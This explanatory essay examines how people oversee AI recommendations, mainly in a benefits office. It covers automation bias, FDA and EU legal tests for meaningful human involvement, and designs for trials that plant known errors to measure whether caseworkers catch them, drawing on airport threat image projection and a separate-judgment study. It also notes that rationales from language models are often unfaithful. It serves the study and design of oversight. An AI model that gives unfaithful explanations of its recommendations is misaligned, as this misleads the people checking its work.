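The FDA's revised guidance on the exemption, issued in January 2026, recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it relies on and how they validated it. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient and point out missing information. Software for urgent decisions generally doesn't qualify, because the professional wouldn't have time to review the basis for a recommendation. This limit is sensible, and the AI Act has no equivalent. A caseworker with under a minute for each claim wouldn't have time for that review either, even though her work isn't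 an emergency.

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA warned that a single recommendation is more likely to cause automation bias than a list of options. Under its 2026 guidance, it now accepts a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate. The 2022 concern sounds plausible, but a list doesn't guarantee safety. When GPT-4 gave radiologists five possible diagnoses, they followed its first suggestion in well over half of the cases where that suggestion was wrong.

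The exemption depends on what the developer intends and what the professional can review, and it doesn't require evidence that professionals catch errors. The drug rationales that the medical students read might come close to qualifying, since a reader could compare each figure with the prescribing guidelines. Experienced doctors might catch more of the AI's errors than the students did, but a developer that skips the FDA's review because of its explanations should have to show that doctors do.

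### Meaningful human involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. An office that puts a caseworker in charge of the final decision may therefore fall outside the rule, but only if her involvement is more than a token gesture. Under guidelines from the EU's data-protection authorities, she must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

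The EU's Court of Justice tightened the test for automated decisions in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that supplies banks with scores. The Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a recommendation that caseworkers almost always follow might count as the decision, even if a person formally approves it.

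The compliance effect therefore has a legal consequence. If rationales raise the number of claims the caseworker accepts from 66 to 82, they bring the system closer to deciding the claims in effect, while making her look better informed.

However, counting overrides would be a poor way to measure meaningful involvement. A caseworker who tossed a coin for each claim would override about half of the recommendations and look independent. One who accepted 99 out of 100 might be careless, or might have checked every file of an excellent system. Meaningful involvement requires authority and competence, but an office also needs to know whether the caseworker overrides the recommendations that are wrong.

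### Green's objection to oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) questions this whole approach to regulating AI. It reviews 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some emphasise that staff may depart from the algorithm's advice, and some require staff to be meaningfully involved, for example by giving them explanations or training.

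Green's first objection is that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and explanations have not reliably fixed this. The second is that the policies make it easier to adopt faulty algorithms, because an agency can point to the person overseeing them. When something goes wrong, frontline staff take the blame for a system that their managers chose and a company built.

The imaginary office, for example, justifies buying a faulty system by promising that a caseworker will review every recommendation, even though it gets fewer claims right with these reviews than the system would alone. If the retired woman complains, the office can tell her that a trained caseworker checked her claim.

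The first objection is now too broad. Since 2022, experiments have found that people catch more errors under some conditions, such as when answers are easy to check or when people get simple warnings. But most of these experiments were short sessions with puzzles or invented tasks, so an agency can't assume the results apply to its own staff.

The second objection applies whenever an agency relies on oversight that nobody has tested, even if people can be good overseers. Green proposes that an agency should first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works, and that the public should then have a say before the agency adopts it. Green is right to put the burden of proof on the agency. But meeting it would be expensive for a small benefits office, which might reasonably rely on the provider's tests if they involved similar caseworkers and claims.

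Article 14 partly meets Green's objection by requiring that people can oversee a system "effectively". Whether it fully meets the objection depends largely on whether the final standard requires evidence that overseers catch errors, or only a description of their screen and training course.

### Explanations for audit, appeal and repair

Defenders of explanations can fairly object to much of the evidence against them, because most of the experiments measure what people do with an explanation just before or after they make a decision. They don't count the appeals that claimants win, the discrimination that auditors uncover or the faults that engineers fix. An explanation that doesn't help the caseworker could still be worth having if it helps claimants, auditors or engineers.

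| Purpose | Who reads it | What the explanation needs |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The caseworker, before the decision | To be quick to check against the file |
| Appeal | The claimant, after the decision | To state the facts and rules in a form she can contest |
| Audit | An auditor, across many decisions | To report what influenced the system |
| Repair | The provider's engineers, after an error | To show where the system went wrong |

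Explanations have the clearest legal basis when people need them to appeal. A manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium, calls the right to an explanation a central pillar of responsible AI, because people often need one before they can claim compensation or go to court. This access-to-justice argument doesn't depend on how well caseworkers catch errors. A person who has lost her benefits also has a claim to know why, even if she doesn't appeal.

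According to AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where the GDPR doesn't already give someone a right to an explanation. The GDPR's right covers decisions a machine makes alone, so Article 86 adds most where a person like the caseworker plays a real part in the decision.

A 2025 case shows what such an explanation might contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested telling her how different data would have changed the result. For the bank's loan refusals, this could mean telling an applicant that the same application from another postcode would have succeeded, which would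 help the applicant far more than a fluent paragraph about income.

Audit and repair also need faithful explanations, and the rationales that language models give often aren't faithful. The logs that Article 26 requires deployers to keep for at least six months may be more useful for these purposes, if they record enough for someone to rerun a case with one detail changed. But six months is rather short for finding a pattern that shows up only across a year of refusals.

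The reply therefore justifies producing explanations and keeping them, but it doesn't justify showing all of them to the caseworker before she decides.

In practice, the purposes are harder to separate, because the easiest way to write the notice is to copy the system's rationale. If the caseworker signs it without checking, the retired woman will read that she has "no deductible expenses" and will have to correct the mistake herself. A caseworker who has to fill in the deductions from the file before the notice can go out will have to look for the taxi receipts.

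## Testing whether oversight catches errors

An office that makes its caseworkers fill in the deductions themselves can test whether this helps them catch errors, and it can test its rationales the same way. The office probably can't get the answer from published research. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, and researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI at work.

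Because the office doesn't know which of the system's recommendations are wrong, it has to plant errors that it does know about.

### Running the trial

Suppose the office wants to find out whether rationales help its caseworkers.

1. It collects mistakes the system has really made, such as refusals that claimants overturned on appeal. Two experienced caseworkers separately confirm the right answer to each.
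2. It copies each closed file and changes the name, address and dates, which gives it a test claim.
3. It runs the test claim through the system to get a recommendation and a rationale.
4. It randomly assigns half of the caseworkers to see rationales with all their claims, and the other half to see only recommendations.
5. It mixes the same test claims into both groups' ordinary work, including some that the system gets right.
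6. It records how often each group overrides the wrong recommendations (H) and the right ones (F).
7. When the trial ends, it shows the caseworkers which errors they missed.

The third step matters because a person inventing a rationale for a wrong refusal might write a clumsy one. Caseworkers would then catch more errors with rationales than they would in real life. If the provider has since fixed the fault, the office can recreate it by withholding the taxi receipts from the system but leaving them in the caseworker's file.

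Using closed files keeps the trial harmless because nobody is waiting for the decision. The office also has to stop test claims from triggering letters or payments. Changing the recommendations on live claims would be more realistic, but someone could lose their benefits if a caseworker missed an error. Caseworkers should know that the office uses test claims, but not which ones they are.

Gaube and colleagues point out that effective oversight depends partly on whether errors are detectable. The office should therefore note whether each file contains enough information to expose the mistake. If it doesn't, a better explanation or a more careful caseworker won't help, and the office needs to collect different documents.

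### How many errors to plant

Suppose caseworkers catch 50% of errors without rationales, and the office wants to be able to detect a fall to 30%. By the usual standards, the trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a fall that large (its power), and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference if there is none. Each group then needs this many decisions on planted errors:

- n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7)]² / (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 93

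Here 0.4 is the average of the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to the 5% and 80% standards.

The formula assumes that decisions are independent, which isn't true of decisions by the same person, because some caseworkers catch more errors than others. Ten decisions by one person therefore give the office less information than one decision by each of ten people. To correct for this, statisticians multiply the required number of decisions by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of planted errors each person judges and ρ measures how similar one person's decisions are to each other. If m is 10 and ρ is 0.1, the office needs 1.9 times as many decisions.

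| Change in errors caught | Planted errors per group if decisions are independent | If each caseworker judges 10 | Caseworkers per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 20% | 39 | 75 | 8 |
| 50% to 30% | 93 | 177 | 18 |
| 50% to 40% | 388 | 738 | 74 |

To detect a difference half as large, the office needs a trial roughly four times the size. A small office can therefore find out whether rationales do serious damage, but probably not whether they make a modest difference.

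The office also needs enough correct recommendations to measure needless overrides. Detecting a fall in the rate of these overrides from 30% to 15% requires about 121 correct recommendations per group, before applying the same correction.

Each caseworker could instead see rationales on a random half of the claims. The office could then compare each person's work with and without rationales, so the test would need fewer decisions. But someone who gets used to skimming rationales may also start skimming files that come without one.

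### When the system is wrong once in 500 cases

If the office relies on real errors instead of planting them, it may have too few to measure how well a caseworker catches them. Suppose its system is wrong on one claim in 500. A caseworker who reviews 2,000 claims in a month will see about four errors. If she catches two of the four, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 93%.

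The office would need 93,000 claims to compare two groups with 93 real errors each, and it would have to recheck every claim to find the errors. At ten minutes per claim, that would take 15,500 hours, or about nine years of full-time work. Overall accuracy would also be a poor measure, because a caseworker who accepts everything is right 99.8% of the time, while one who catches half the errors without any needless overrides is right 99.9% of the time.

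People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained people are affected too, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists radiologists and US airport screeners among them. Some jobs routinely involve such rare targets. Breast screening in North America, for example, finds only three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

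The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce it in seven ways, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only adding short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms.

These experiments used images, so the effect may be larger or smaller for someone reading a benefits file. But if 20% of the recommendations in a trial are wrong, caseworkers may catch a far larger share of the errors than they would with a system that is wrong 0.2% of the time. The office should therefore plant only a few errors. If 3% of claims contain one, a caseworker who reviews 100 claims a day will see ten planted errors in three or four days.

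Planting errors as a permanent practice could also give caseworkers a better reason to check. If a check costs $2, as in the earlier example, and one claim in 500 has an error, the office would have to pay a bonus of more than $1,250 for each right decision to make checking worthwhile. If it also planted errors in 3% of claims and paid the bonus on those too, about $78 would be enough.

### Planted threats in airport security

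Airports have planted errors in this way since at least 2005. Threat image projection (TIP) inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system reveals whether it was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the planted image, so the test doesn't let a real threat through.

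Many countries require TIP. In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) sets the rules for it. Screeners must get no warning that a planted image is coming, but they must see a message afterwards, whether or not they spotted it. The authorities must check that the images are realistic and up to date. The system must store each screener's results for at least a year.

The UK kept these rules when it left the EU. Under the UK version of the European Commission regulation, X-ray screeners can train on the job with TIP instead of spending six hours every six months on other image training. An airport that does this needs a library of at least 6,000 images showing 1,500 different threat items, and must evaluate every screener's performance every six months. The AI Act's articles on oversight contain no comparable test.

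The best evidence on whether TIP measures anything useful comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. They analysed almost 1.2 million planted images seen by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security, and screeners found 79% of these items. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had 48% higher odds of passing a covert test, which would mean a detection rate of about 85% instead of 79% for an average screener.

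In the earlier years, about 100 images per screener were enough for a rough comparison, but a score reliable enough to have consequences for an individual needed several hundred. A benefits office that plants ten errors per caseworker can compare two groups, but it shouldn't discipline anyone over the result, because someone who catches five of the ten could have a true detection rate anywhere from 19% to 81%.

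Screeners caught more planted images over the years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether they had become better at the job or had come to recognise the images. The results therefore don't show that TIP makes screeners better at finding real threats. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* gives some reason for caution, since it found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

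Another problem is that some planted images look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 professional screeners rate the realism of 600 planted images. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, either because the item looked artificial or because no terrorist would put it there, as with a gun lying on top of a small purse. They judged 8% of the images unrealistic when the item was inside a bag and 65% when it was among loose objects in a tray. Unrealistic images are probably easier to spot, so scores on planted images likely overstate how many real threats screeners find.

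Airport screeners may soon face the caseworker's problem more directly, as software starts to detect prohibited items for them. The European civil aviation body ECAC (2026) planned to write a concept paper this year on using TIP with such software.

### Letting the person and the AI judge separately

If a trial shows that rationales don't help, the office could stop asking caseworkers to judge the system's advice. Berger and colleagues studied an arrangement that needs no explanations:

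1. A person and the AI each decide the case without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without AI help.

Separate judgment was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall. The datasets contained more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people and covered skin cancer, colonoscopies, online reviews, deepfakes, news headlines and predictions of rearrest. The second person had to step in on 20% to 49% of cases.

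The method works like a majority vote between two people and the AI. If each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But if the people are right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, as in the hotel-review dataset, the majority is right about 69% of the time, and the office would do better to follow the AI alone.

The comparison with explained advice is less convincing. Separate judgment did better in 11 of 16 comparisons, about the same in two and worse in three. But in three of those 11, people saw the AI's explanation without its verdict, so they had no recommendation to follow. In another four, the probability that separate judgment was better by at least one percentage point was only 51% to 55%.

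More importantly for oversight, separate judgment was worse at catching the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, final decisions were about 12 percentage points less accurate than with ordinary advice. The second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, while people who saw wrong advice that contradicted their own answer rejected it 80% of the time. Overall accuracy still rose because the AI was right in 77% of cases, and people with ordinary advice had often ignored its correct answers.

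The caseworker's figures show the same trade-off. On her own, she disagrees with the system on 12 of the 20 claims it gets wrong and 40 of the 80 it gets right, so a colleague would have to decide 52 claims. The table gives results for two kinds of colleague: one who is as accurate as she is on each kind of claim, and an expert who is right on 90% of the disputed claims.

| | Errors caught | Needless overrides | Correct decisions |
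|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker sees the recommendation without an explanation | 10 | 24 | 66 |
| Separate judgment, similar colleague | 7 | 20 | 67 |
| Separate judgment, expert colleague | 11 | 4 | 87 |

With a similar colleague, the office gains one correct decision and catches three fewer errors. The expert makes the arrangement worthwhile, and Berger and colleagues likewise suggest reserving the most skilled people for disputed cases. But the 100 claims would take about 25 hours of staff time at ten minutes per judgment.

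The researchers only simulated this procedure, by combining answers from people who had each judged the cases alone. In a real office, the second person would know that the first had disagreed with the system and might be more careful as a result. The procedure also misses any error that the first person and the AI both make.

### Objections to planting errors

The most practical objection is that a trial takes too much time and too many staff. If preparing and confirming a test claim takes two hours, 30 of them take 60 hours, and many offices don't have the 36 caseworkers needed for a trial of the size worked out above. Offices that use the same system could share test claims and run one trial together, or ask the provider to run it.

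Caseworkers might also game the test by warning each other about test claims, or by overriding anything that looks odd in case it is a test. Using each test claim only once per person, and retiring it after the trial, would limit the effect of warnings. Measuring needless overrides would reveal indiscriminate overriding. Even if caseworkers recognise some test claims, both groups see the same ones, so the comparison between the groups may be more trustworthy than either group's score. The comparison would still be misleading if the rationales revealed which claims were tests, for example by mentioning a date that the office forgot to change.

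The office can plant only the kinds of error it already knows about. If the system has started to misread a new type of pension statement, caseworkers could do well on every test claim and still miss all the real errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the cases where the overseer agreed with the AI. These audits can uncover new kinds of error, which the office can then plant, but they are slow when errors are rare. If one accepted claim in 500 has an error, the office would have to recheck about 1,500 accepted claims for a 95% chance of finding one. Rechecking files one at a time could also miss a bias against certain postcodes.

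Some cases have no agreed right answer. Two experienced caseworkers may disagree about whether a taxi ride shared with a neighbour counts as medical travel, and experts often disagree about which job applicant or funding proposal is best. Leaving such cases out makes the trial easier to score, but its results then apply only to clear cases, where explanations may work differently. People who disagree about a decision can still agree that its rationale misquotes a rule or overlooks a receipt, so the office can include disputed claims with such mistakes and record whether the caseworker notices them.
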